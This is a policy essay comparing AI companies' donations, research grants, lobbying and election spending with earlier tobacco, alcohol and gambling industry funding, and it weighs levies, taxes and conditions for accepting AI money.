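None of the six directors named at the launch of RAISE US works for an AI developer. Besides the two founders, they come from education and philanthropy, and one works for a donor, the Schusterman family's philanthropic organisation. The 23 advisers include the economists David Autor and Raj Chetty, the head of the AFL-CIO union federation, and executives from donors such as Bank of America and Blackstone, but nobody from the four technology backers. Cigarette makers also had no seats on the board of the foundation behind the truth campaign, but a binding settlement required them to pay, whereas donors to RAISE US can decline to renew their gifts.

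Companies can also influence the work directly, as RAISE US invites employers, including AI developers, to help design its pilot programmes. The first four states to take part are Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. Arkansas is getting help with an AI-powered careers platform, and Maryland will expand a year of paid service in fields such as healthcare. Other pilots will test wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paid job, and short-time compensation, which partly replaces lost wages when an employer cuts hours instead of staff. The states will share the cost, and about 15 employees and consultants will oversee the pilots, according to PYMNTS's *New Bipartisan Non-Profit Aims to Ease AI-Driven Workforce Transition* (2026).

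The group's Policy Lab, which will recommend policies to state and federal lawmakers, takes no corporate money. This is a useful safeguard, but it is unclear whether a gift from the OpenAI Foundation counts as corporate. Corporate donations to the rest of RAISE US also free up more of its philanthropic money for the lab. RAISE US has a separate $1 million partnership with the National Governors Association to promote the development of state AI policy (*NGA, RAISE US Announce $1 Million Partnership*). The group therefore has close contact with the officials who could regulate its donors.

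In an interview at the launch, Raimondo said RAISE US was "not planning to wade into the national tax debate" (Chalfant, 2026, *Raimondo launches AI project with backing of tech giants*). Speaking for herself, she added that she felt "queasy" about government ownership of companies. A group funded by AI developers is thus staying out of the debate over taxing them. It may have good reason to, because it works with both Republican and Democratic governors and could easily lose some of them over a federal tax. RAISE US does intend to make recommendations on unemployment insurance and on incentives for companies to keep their workers, whereas Drinkaware's founding agreement barred it from discussing policy at all.

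Raimondo presents the group as a stopgap, not a replacement for government. She told Axios that it was meant to "fill the gap right now" while the federal government was doing too little, and said elsewhere that she expected it to intervene if many jobs disappeared at once. She hopes officials will then use the pilots' findings, in which case the donations will have helped to produce public policy. But officials could also delay acting because the pilots are still running, and RAISE US plans to spend its first $500 million over three to four years.

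### What retraining costs and achieves

Boston Consulting Group estimated that AI could eliminate as many as 25 million American jobs in five years, according to ABC News' *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026). The company donates to RAISE US and advises it without charge. Retraining costs vary widely between a short course and a college programme, so the $10,000 per worker used here is only an assumption.

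At that price, $735 million would retrain 73,500 people, or 0.3% of those 25 million. Retraining all 25 million would cost $250 billion. That is about a third of the $725 billion that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend on AI in 2026, according to The Decoder's *The companies most likely to automate your job*. Holcomb has said that even $1 billion would not meet the need. The pilots are meant to find methods that governments can pay for on a larger scale, so the pilots' value depends mainly on whether those methods work.

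Raimondo acknowledges that traditional retraining is often ineffective. In a large federal evaluation, *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2017), Fortson, Rotz and colleagues randomly assigned jobseekers in 28 areas to different levels of help. Over the next 30 months, people with access to training money as well as job-search help and counselling earned no more than people with access to only the help and counselling. But many people without access to the money found training elsewhere, which made any difference harder to detect.

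Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) found better results for Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal scheme for people who lose their jobs to foreign competition. Some officials approved more applications than others, so similar workers' chances of getting help depended on who handled their case. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although the yearly gain had disappeared by the end. The scheme also paid people an income while they trained, so training alone may not explain the gain.

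*Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) describes how programmes that train people for jobs in a particular industry have done well in randomised trials. But these programmes screened their applicants and mostly served low-wage workers, so a mid-career accountant might gain less. Retraining also requires a job to move into, and AI could eliminate some of those jobs too.

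### Anthropic's two funds

Anthropic's research fund is meant to find out which policies would help. According to Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), most grants will be $5 million to $30 million, enough for roughly seven to 40 projects. Universities, research institutes and experienced nonprofits can apply. Most of these grants will be much larger than those OpenAI offered for research on teenagers, which were at most $1 million per project, so they are less open to the complaint that companies pay for studies too small to give clear answers.

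Anthropic's agenda covers policies that could cost AI companies money. The company invites studies comparing taxes on corporate profits, capital gains, computing power and automation, as well as public ownership stakes and guaranteed jobs. It seeks research organisations willing to publish what they learn at key stages, whereas OpenAI's teenage programme only encourages publication. These terms make research capture less likely, but Anthropic still sets the priorities. Most of those priorities concern supporting workers or sharing AI's gains, and none directly covers legal limits on using AI to replace people.

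The share fund could be much larger. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company might use the fund for large donations to nonprofits or for payments to particular groups of people, and gives job disruption as one example of a problem it could address. If Anthropic were worth $1 trillion, 5% of it would be worth $50 billion, nearly 70 times the total pledged to RAISE US.

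The fund could receive another 2% of the shares each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline, but only if the board agrees. If the baseline were also $1 trillion, the stake could rise to 7%, or $105 billion, once the company was worth $1.5 trillion.

Anthropic would own the fund outright, as a limited liability company rather than a charity. The company says this structure will make it easier to switch between forms of giving, and that none of the shares will fund lobbying or political donations. Unlike a charity, however, a company's subsidiary has no general duty to use its assets for charitable purposes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that, three days after the announcement, Anthropic had not yet disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money.

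Anthropic also says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. This includes its founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth and a programme that matches employees' share donations, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The founders and employees may choose different causes, so the 20% is not a single fund for displaced workers.

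### The OpenAI Foundation and newsrooms

The 163 charities work in community support, arts and culture, or local journalism, and will receive an average of about $307,000 each to help them explore uses of AI. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), JustFix in New York is exploring tools to help renters deal with eviction, and the Nashville Jazz Workshop plans to make its concert archive searchable. Few of the projects that the foundation highlights deal with harm AI has done, so although they may be worthwhile, a minister or senator could hardly cite them as a reason not to regulate chatbots.

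The foundation's main answer to concerns about influence is that the grants are unrestricted. Recipients may use any company's AI tools or none. Google's support for helpline training, by contrast, comes with software built on Google's own model. Unrestricted money also lets a charity pay its rent or staff, which project grants often do not cover. But the foundation still decides whom to fund next time. Few of this year's recipients had received grants in the 2025 round, so a charity would be unwise to count on another grant.

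Critics also object to who controls the foundation. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website, notes that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of OpenAI's for-profit company. Under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation had a year to add a director who did not sit on both boards. It appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. According to the website, OpenAI met the minimum requirement but not the intent behind it.

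Some overlap between the boards is expected because the foundation is supposed to control the company, but it still creates a conflict of interest over grants. If a charity funded by the foundation campaigned for a tax on OpenAI, most of the foundation's directors would also have a duty to the company that would pay the tax. The website's case is based on the structure of the boards and gives no example of a charity losing money for criticising OpenAI.

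Newsrooms are in a more awkward position because they report on the company. Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the news organisation ProPublica, estimates that OpenAI has already paid American newsrooms $25 million in cash, which he says makes it the largest corporate supporter of American journalism (*How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, 2026). Some of the money went through two journalism charities that have been his clients. His total combines money from the company and the foundation and leaves out several large one-off gifts.

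Tofel thinks OpenAI probably sees the money as marketing that might also "blunt any impulses toward regulation or taxation". He expects the funding to stop eventually. Facebook was once a significant funder of news but later withdrew. He thinks Google largely did the same because it found publishers ungrateful and increasingly in favour of regulation, especially in Canada.

He does not tell newsrooms to refuse the money and trusts editors to stay independent, though he thinks larger gifts make it more tempting to go easy on a donor. He wants newsrooms to tell readers when an AI company ultimately paid for a project, even if the money came through an intermediary, and to spend more on investigating AI companies. Researchers could test whether the grants affect coverage by comparing how funded and unfunded newsrooms cover OpenAI before and after the grants.

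### Taxes before Congress

Several members of Congress want to require AI companies by law to fund support for workers. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) describes bills by Senators Mark Kelly and Bernie Sanders, neither of which had a co-sponsor in late September. Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026) describes a House bill by Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee that would tax tokens, the small units of data that AI models process.

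| Bill | Who would pay | Tax | What it would fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | The largest technology companies | New taxes on digital advertising, AI use and "excess profits"; rates not given | Routes into service jobs, small-business programmes, higher unemployment benefits |
| House token tax | Major AI companies | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever raises more | Jobs in construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care |
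| Sanders's wealth fund | AI companies with annual sales above $200 million | A single 50% tax, paid in shares | Payments to taxpayers, education, health care, housing |

Kelly's fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury, which the taxes would repay over time. A council of experts, including some from labour and higher education, would oversee it. Unemployment benefits would replace at least 75% of wages for 26 weeks. Someone who had earned $1,000 a week would receive at least $19,500, about twice the retraining cost assumed above.

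Even at its lowest rate of 3%, the House bill's tax would raise $735 million a year on $24.5 billion of AI revenue, as much as donors have promised RAISE US over several years. Unlike the fixed rates of Britain's gambling levy, the bill's rate would rise once unemployment passed 5%, so funding would increase as more people needed help. However, unemployment also rises in ordinary recessions, when AI companies would pay more for job losses they had not caused.

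A token tax would also make AI more expensive to use, which gives employers a reason to keep some workers they might otherwise replace. In this respect it is like an upstream rule, whereas retraining helps people only once their jobs are at risk or gone. But companies might pass the cost on to customers, including hospitals and schools. Anthropic's research agenda notes that there is little evidence about who would bear such taxes.

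Anthropic's public position does not fit a simple account of industry funding as a substitute for regulation. *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested funding a universal basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or higher taxes on capital gains. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that voluntary action "isn't a substitute for a government response", which a company would have little reason to publish if it wanted its donations to replace regulation.

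The commitment is weaker than it may appear. Amodei proposed a basic income for a future in which AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, and in its policy summary Anthropic calls for new tax revenue only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. The House tax would apply even with unemployment below 5%. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered when Fortune asked whether they supported the proposed taxes. Their lobbying on particular bills would be better evidence of their position than general statements about the future.

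Sanders's bill is the closest compulsory equivalent to Anthropic's share fund. He introduced it in June, four months before Anthropic offered a 5% stake. The bill would take a stake ten times as large and give the public voting shares, while Anthropic would keep control of its own fund. Anthropic's offer could make a compulsory stake seem less necessary, but the company was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to announce the plan in October. With no co-sponsors, the bill already had little prospect of passing before the offer.

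## What the cases share, where AI differs, and what follows for AI policy

Companies controlled the money in most of these cases, but what happened to research and regulation varied a good deal.

| Case | Who controls the money | What the service may say or do | What happened to research | What happened to rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette makers' research and youth campaigns | The companies and their lawyers | Youth advertisements left out health effects | Reviewers with industry ties rarely found passive smoking harmful | A federal bill died in 1998, mainly because of lobbying |
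| 1998 settlement and the truth campaign | A binding agreement set the payments; states and a foundation spent them | The campaign could attack the industry but not "vilify" a company | Foundation staff helped to evaluate their own campaign | Marketing limits came in the same agreement |
| Foundation for a Smoke-Free World | Philip Morris International, until 2023 | Its purpose matched the company's plans | Critics found methods like those of older industry bodies | The WHO refused to work with it |
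| Drinkaware and the Responsibility Deal | Drinks companies | Drinkaware could not lobby or discuss policy | Evaluators judged that 65% of companies' actions were not new | England dropped minimum pricing; Scotland adopted it |
| US drinking trial | Drinks companies, through a foundation | Not a service | The design could find a benefit and miss a harm | No known effect |
| GambleAware | Gambling companies set the amount; the charity spent it | It called for stricter advertising rules | Studies concentrated on gamblers, not products | A minister cited donations against a levy; stake limits and a levy still came |
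| Gambling levies | The law sets payments; public bodies spend them | Companies cannot cut funding over criticism | New Zealand did not review whether its strategy worked | Both countries also restricted products |
| Google.org's hotline money | Google | No published conditions or recipients | Companies hold the referral figures | California required crisis protocols before the pledge |
| OpenAI's research grants | OpenAI chooses most of the projects | Researchers may publish; one programme promises it | OpenAI offers no usage data | California passed a stricter chatbot law in 2026 |
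| AI funds for workers | Donors decide whether to renew | RAISE US stays out of the tax debate | Anthropic invites studies of taxes on AI | Bills to tax AI have not passed |

### Which safeguards held

An independent board made little difference when the funder had already set the organisation's purpose. Respected scientists advised the Council for Tobacco Research on ordinary grants while lawyers chose the special projects. Drinkaware removed industry representatives from its board, but its founding agreement still kept it out of policy debates. GambleAware is the best evidence that an independent board can matter, because it recommended health warnings and tighter advertising limits once its trustees had no industry ties. But public opinion was turning against gambling advertising in the same years, so the change of board may not fully explain those recommendations.

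For services, it mattered more whether the payer could withdraw the funding. Cigarette makers could not cancel their settlement payments when the truth campaign attacked them, and the campaign they did control never criticised them. But politicians may still cut funding that companies cannot, as Florida's legislators did when they removed almost all the money for their state's successful youth campaign.

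In research, the choice of question mattered most, and researchers needed to make it before they spoke to the funder. The drinks companies knew what the US trial would measure before a foundation began to handle their money. Public control does not guarantee good questions. New Zealand's health ministry controlled its own research budget and still did not find out whether its services worked.

The weakest safeguards relied on funding recipients to use the freedoms they were given or to disclose their industry ties. The researcher who reviewed sudden infant death had the final say over the text but still softened the conclusion. Researchers at Duke University had the right to publish their planned evaluations of Philip Morris's quit-smoking website but never did. A duty to publish by a fixed date would have been harder to avoid.

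### Likenesses to the older industries

Philip Morris set up its youth programme while states were suing it, and Google and OpenAI announced grants while families were suing them. By March 2026 at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations, according to EPIC (2026), an American privacy and digital rights group. The evidence of motive is weaker for the AI companies. A Philip Morris memo linked youth smoking to the threat of marketing restrictions, but no comparable memo about AI grants is public. The lawsuits could reveal one, since the tobacco papers came out through litigation.

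Break reminders and parental controls in AI products also resemble the gambling industry's advice to set limits and take breaks, because they leave users and parents to manage the risk. But while the Senet Group's chair blamed gambling losses on vulnerable people, OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) says that responsibility "should not fall primarily on parents or young people themselves". It calls on companies to build in safeguards by default, and some protections in ChatGPT for Teens apply automatically.

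In Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026), Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group, accuses OpenAI of following the "same old playbook" and offering half-measures to quiet public anger. Whether he is right depends on whether the default settings work, which outsiders cannot easily check.

The cases are most alike in that companies control the data. AI companies are in a stronger position than cigarette makers were, because outsiders cannot see what a chatbot tells its users. California's new chatbot law requires independent audits, which may show auditors some of what chatbots say, but academic researchers would still need their own access.

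### Differences from the older industries

Chatbots have large benefits that cigarettes lack. OpenAI (2026) told California's governor in a letter that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT turn to it in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity. This is the company's own figure, and the same teenagers may also confide in the chatbot when they are distressed. But these benefits are a good reason not to copy tobacco policy, which aims to reduce total use.

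Many chatbot harms also depend on design. In the *DistressBench* tests, the worst model was more than four times as likely as the best to miss a step needed to connect someone with help. A company could close much of that gap without losing users. A cigarette maker has no such option, and a bookmaker that slows down a game usually earns less from it.

This difference helps AI companies because regulators can make chatbots safer without restricting access to them. But it also makes paying for a helpline a poorer substitute for changing the product, since the change may be cheap. Companion chatbots may be an exception, since emotional attachment is much of what their makers sell.

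A bookmaker earns more when customers lose more, so the people it harms can be among its most valuable customers. Anthropic appears to make money differently. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that more than 11,900 organisations and "prosumers" each brought the company at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. Customers who spend that much are far more likely to be writing software than looking for companionship. But at $100,000 each, they would account for only $1.19 billion, less than 4% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so the customer count does not show where most of the revenue came from.

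No developer appears to have published the share of its revenue that comes from distressed or emotionally dependent users. A flat-rate subscriber who talks to a chatbot all night costs the company more in computing but pays no more, which reduces the incentive to encourage overuse. Attachment may still keep that person subscribed, though, and a company that sells advertising would gain from longer conversations. The claim that AI revenue does not depend on harmed users is therefore plausible for Anthropic's sales to businesses but untested for companion apps.

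### What AI companies have done about regulation

OpenAI's position on children's chatbot laws in California changed within a year. In 2025 its lobbyists opposed a bill co-sponsored by the child advocacy group Common Sense Media, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. The two organisations then backed rival ballot measures, which they merged in January 2026 into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said the measure would ban advertising aimed at children, require companies to use technology to identify child users, and prevent chatbots from manipulating children through emotional dependency.

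EPIC and other groups asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. They argued that its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. By then, the sponsors had put the measure on hold and turned to the legislature.

On 28 August 2026 OpenAI wrote to Newsom in support of a different bill, SB 1119, which he signed on 10 September. The law limits the time minors can spend with chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Companies could be liable for failing to act.

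OpenAI thus supported an upstream rule on its own product, which is strong evidence against the idea that it funds research to avoid all regulation. It may, though, have preferred this law to a harsher one. Its letter praised the bill for preserving teenagers' access to AI, and ChatGPT for Teens already had several features the law requires, so complying may cost OpenAI less than it costs smaller rivals.

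AI companies' federal lobbying has grown quickly. OpenAI spent $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, nearly double its earlier level, and Anthropic's spending nearly tripled to $3.53 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that the two companies and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter (Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

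These totals do not show what the companies asked for, and POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight. A company's gifts can also be large relative to its lobbying spending. OpenAI has offered $9 million for research on mental health and children, about four times what it spent on federal lobbying in half a year.

Election spending is much larger. Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates, put $250 million from the cryptocurrency and AI industries into the 2026 midterms. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes $170 million of that to crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI.

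The AI money did not all go to one side. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm a16z as trying to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promote them. An analysis by The Intercept, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), traces much of the money behind the largest network, Leading the Future, to an OpenAI executive or investors in the company. Those contributions are distinct from money given by OpenAI itself.

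Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, according to the New York Post report *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). Some members of Congress suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would burden its competitors. That possibility is a reason for lawmakers to ask which other companies could comply with the rules, though such a motive would not make the rules bad.

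Leading the Future and the Public First network spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature. Bores lost in June. The $21.3 million is more than twice what OpenAI has offered for research on chatbot harm.

The industry did worse in November. By then its super PACs had changed tactics in response to a backlash from both parties (Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Most of the Republicans they supported lost, including the South Carolina candidate they had backed most heavily (Stan (2026), *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). For anyone studying what delays AI rules, this spending is a better place to start than the grants, because its purpose is openly political and its targets are on record.

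### The children's safety coalition

In April 2026 the San Francisco Standard reported that OpenAI had been funding a children's safety coalition without some members' knowledge. OpenAI's role was already in public state records. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), filed in January, gives the committee's name as "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI".

The claim that members did not know rests on the Standard's interviews. According to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, the coalition did not mention OpenAI on its website or in its messages to child safety groups. Wilkins's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* reports that at least two organisations withdrew their support after learning of the connection. Golin found out beforehand and declined to join. The headline of Wilkins's article overstates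 this connection, because the coalition asked these groups for endorsements and did not fund their work.

OpenAI had pledged $10 million to promote the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, according to Gizmodo. That is slightly more than the combined funding for its three research programmes. The coalition wanted rules on chatbots, so this was not an attempt to replace regulation with a service. It was closer to the way some US charities echoed their donors' comments on proposed federal rules. An endorsement is less useful to a lawmaker if the group giving it did not know who had asked for it.

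### Five policy choices

Voluntary gifts are the fastest option. A company could send money to an overstretched helpline this month, and publishing the conditions of the gift would let outsiders see what the company had agreed to. But the company could still stop paying, and a gift doesn't change the product. Gifts are therefore most useful as a stopgap while lawmakers set up something more secure.

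A levy with an independent commissioner would make payment compulsory and take the choice of recipients away from companies. It would also raise money from companies that pay little ordinary tax. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable, and it includes a tax on AI revenue among its options. Britain's experience suggests that the new commissioner should start paying services before the old funder stops. Like a gift, a levy does not change the product unless the rate depends on the product's safety.

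A settlement could create a foundation, as the 1998 tobacco settlement did. A court in California has already combined many of the mental health cases against OpenAI, so one agreement could compensate families and fund research or helplines. It should leave out the tobacco settlement's clauses on vilification and market share. Tying payments to market share would be especially risky in AI, where one company's quarterly revenue can grow twelvefold in a year. Plaintiffs would first need a strong enough case to force a settlement.

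The "digital harm tax" targets the product itself. In *Gen Alpha can't write emails to grandma without ChatGPT*, May (2026) proposes a tax on compulsive features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and endless chat, and tax deductions for companies that protect children, for example by alerting parents to mental health concerns. The appeal is that a company could avoid the tax by improving its design. May runs a digital wellness app and so has an interest in the subject, but the proposal should be judged on its merits.

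May's proposal has two practical problems. A deduction is worth nothing to a company with no taxable profit, so the reward would have to be a cash credit or a lower rate of the new tax. Tax officials would also have to define "endless chat". An hours-long conversation may show dependence, or the chatbot may be keeping a suicidal person talking until help arrives. May's model is a 2005 European "Green Tax", but the EU's main climate scheme from that year is a market in emission permits under a falling cap. California has taken a simpler route with SB 1119, which directly limits minors' time with chatbots.

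Liability also gives companies a reason to change how they design their products, and it does not require lawmakers to list the harmful features in advance. But it works slowly and compensates only those who sue. A standard of reasonable care would reduce the risk that companies react to lawsuits by making chatbots blunter with distressed users.

Where better chatbot design would prevent a harm, design rules and liability should come first, because a helpline cannot undo a death. But some people will be in crisis however well chatbots are designed, and a levy is the most dependable way to make AI companies help pay for the services those people use.

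### A levy on Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rijo. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives a figure of $17 billion for the third quarter. The table applies two British gambling rates to these figures: the 0.1% that GambleAware used to ask companies for, and the 1.1% that online operators must now pay.

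| Period | Anthropic's revenue | At 0.1% | At 1.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $17 million | $187 million |
| First nine months of 2026 | $33.3 billion | $33.3 million | $366 million |
| First nine months of 2025 | $2.56 billion | $2.6 million | $28 million |

For the first nine months of 2026, the lower rate would bring in a little more than Google.org has promised crisis hotlines over three years. The higher rate would bring in about 40 times as much as OpenAI has offered for research on mental health and children.

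Anthropic's own gifts compare better. Its $200 million research fund is six times the lower figure and more than half the higher one, although a levy would recur every year and the fund may not. In the third quarter, Anthropic also recorded $2 billion in charges tied to a programme that matches employees' donations, more than ten times what a 1.1% levy would have cost it that quarter. A levy would let a public body choose the cause instead of the company and its staff, and that body could send the money to helplines, though Anthropic would not necessarily give more.

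The British rules would undercharge a fast-growing AI company, as the 2025 row shows. Britain charges most gambling companies on the previous year's yield, which works for an industry that changes slowly. Anthropic's revenue grew thirteenfold between the two nine-month periods, so a levy based on the earlier period would raise $28 million instead of $366 million. An AI levy would need to use current revenue, perhaps with quarterly payments.

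Gambling yield is what customers lose, so it rises with one of the main harms of gambling. Anthropic's revenue is what customers pay for a service, and much of it may have no connection with anyone's distress. Under a levy on all AI revenue, a free companion app with thousands of suicidal users could owe almost nothing, while a company selling coding tools to banks would owe millions. The levy could also charge the same spending twice, once when an app company pays for a model and again when its customers pay for the app.

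The cost of a levy would also fall differently on AI companies. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and a 1.1% levy on its revenue would have increased that loss by a third. Lawmakers could instead charge only on revenue from consumer chatbots, with a minimum payment for free services that have many users. Or they could charge companies for each person they refer to a helpline, but that would reward companies for referring fewer people.

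### Conditions for accepting AI money

A helpline or university that wants an AI company's money could ask for these terms:

1. **The company commits the money for several years and cannot cancel it over criticism.** GambleAware's income fell sharply when a voluntary pledge ended before the levy began.
2. **The recipient may criticise the product and campaign for laws.** Drinkaware's founding agreement kept it from discussing the policies most likely to reduce drinking.
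3. **Outside experts choose the research question and design before the company sees them.** Drinks executives had asked whether the US trial would count breast cancer before they agreed to pay for it.
4. **Researchers register their plans and publish the results by a fixed date.** Duke's evaluations of QuitAssist never appeared.
5. **A panel that the company does not appoint decides who can study its data.** Gambling operators could refuse access to betting records.
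6. **The recipient names the company wherever the work appears.** The public registry entry for the drinking trial did not mention the drinks companies.
7. **The company reports how many people it sends to a helpline and pays for the extra contacts.** Chatbots now refer users to services that may receive nothing for answering them.

A small helpline that is short of money can hardly insist on all seven, because unlike the NHS it has no general budget to fall back on. Helplines would have more bargaining power if they agreed on common terms, so that a company could not take its money to whichever one asked for least. Public funders could help by guaranteeing to replace a company's funding for a year if it withdrew.
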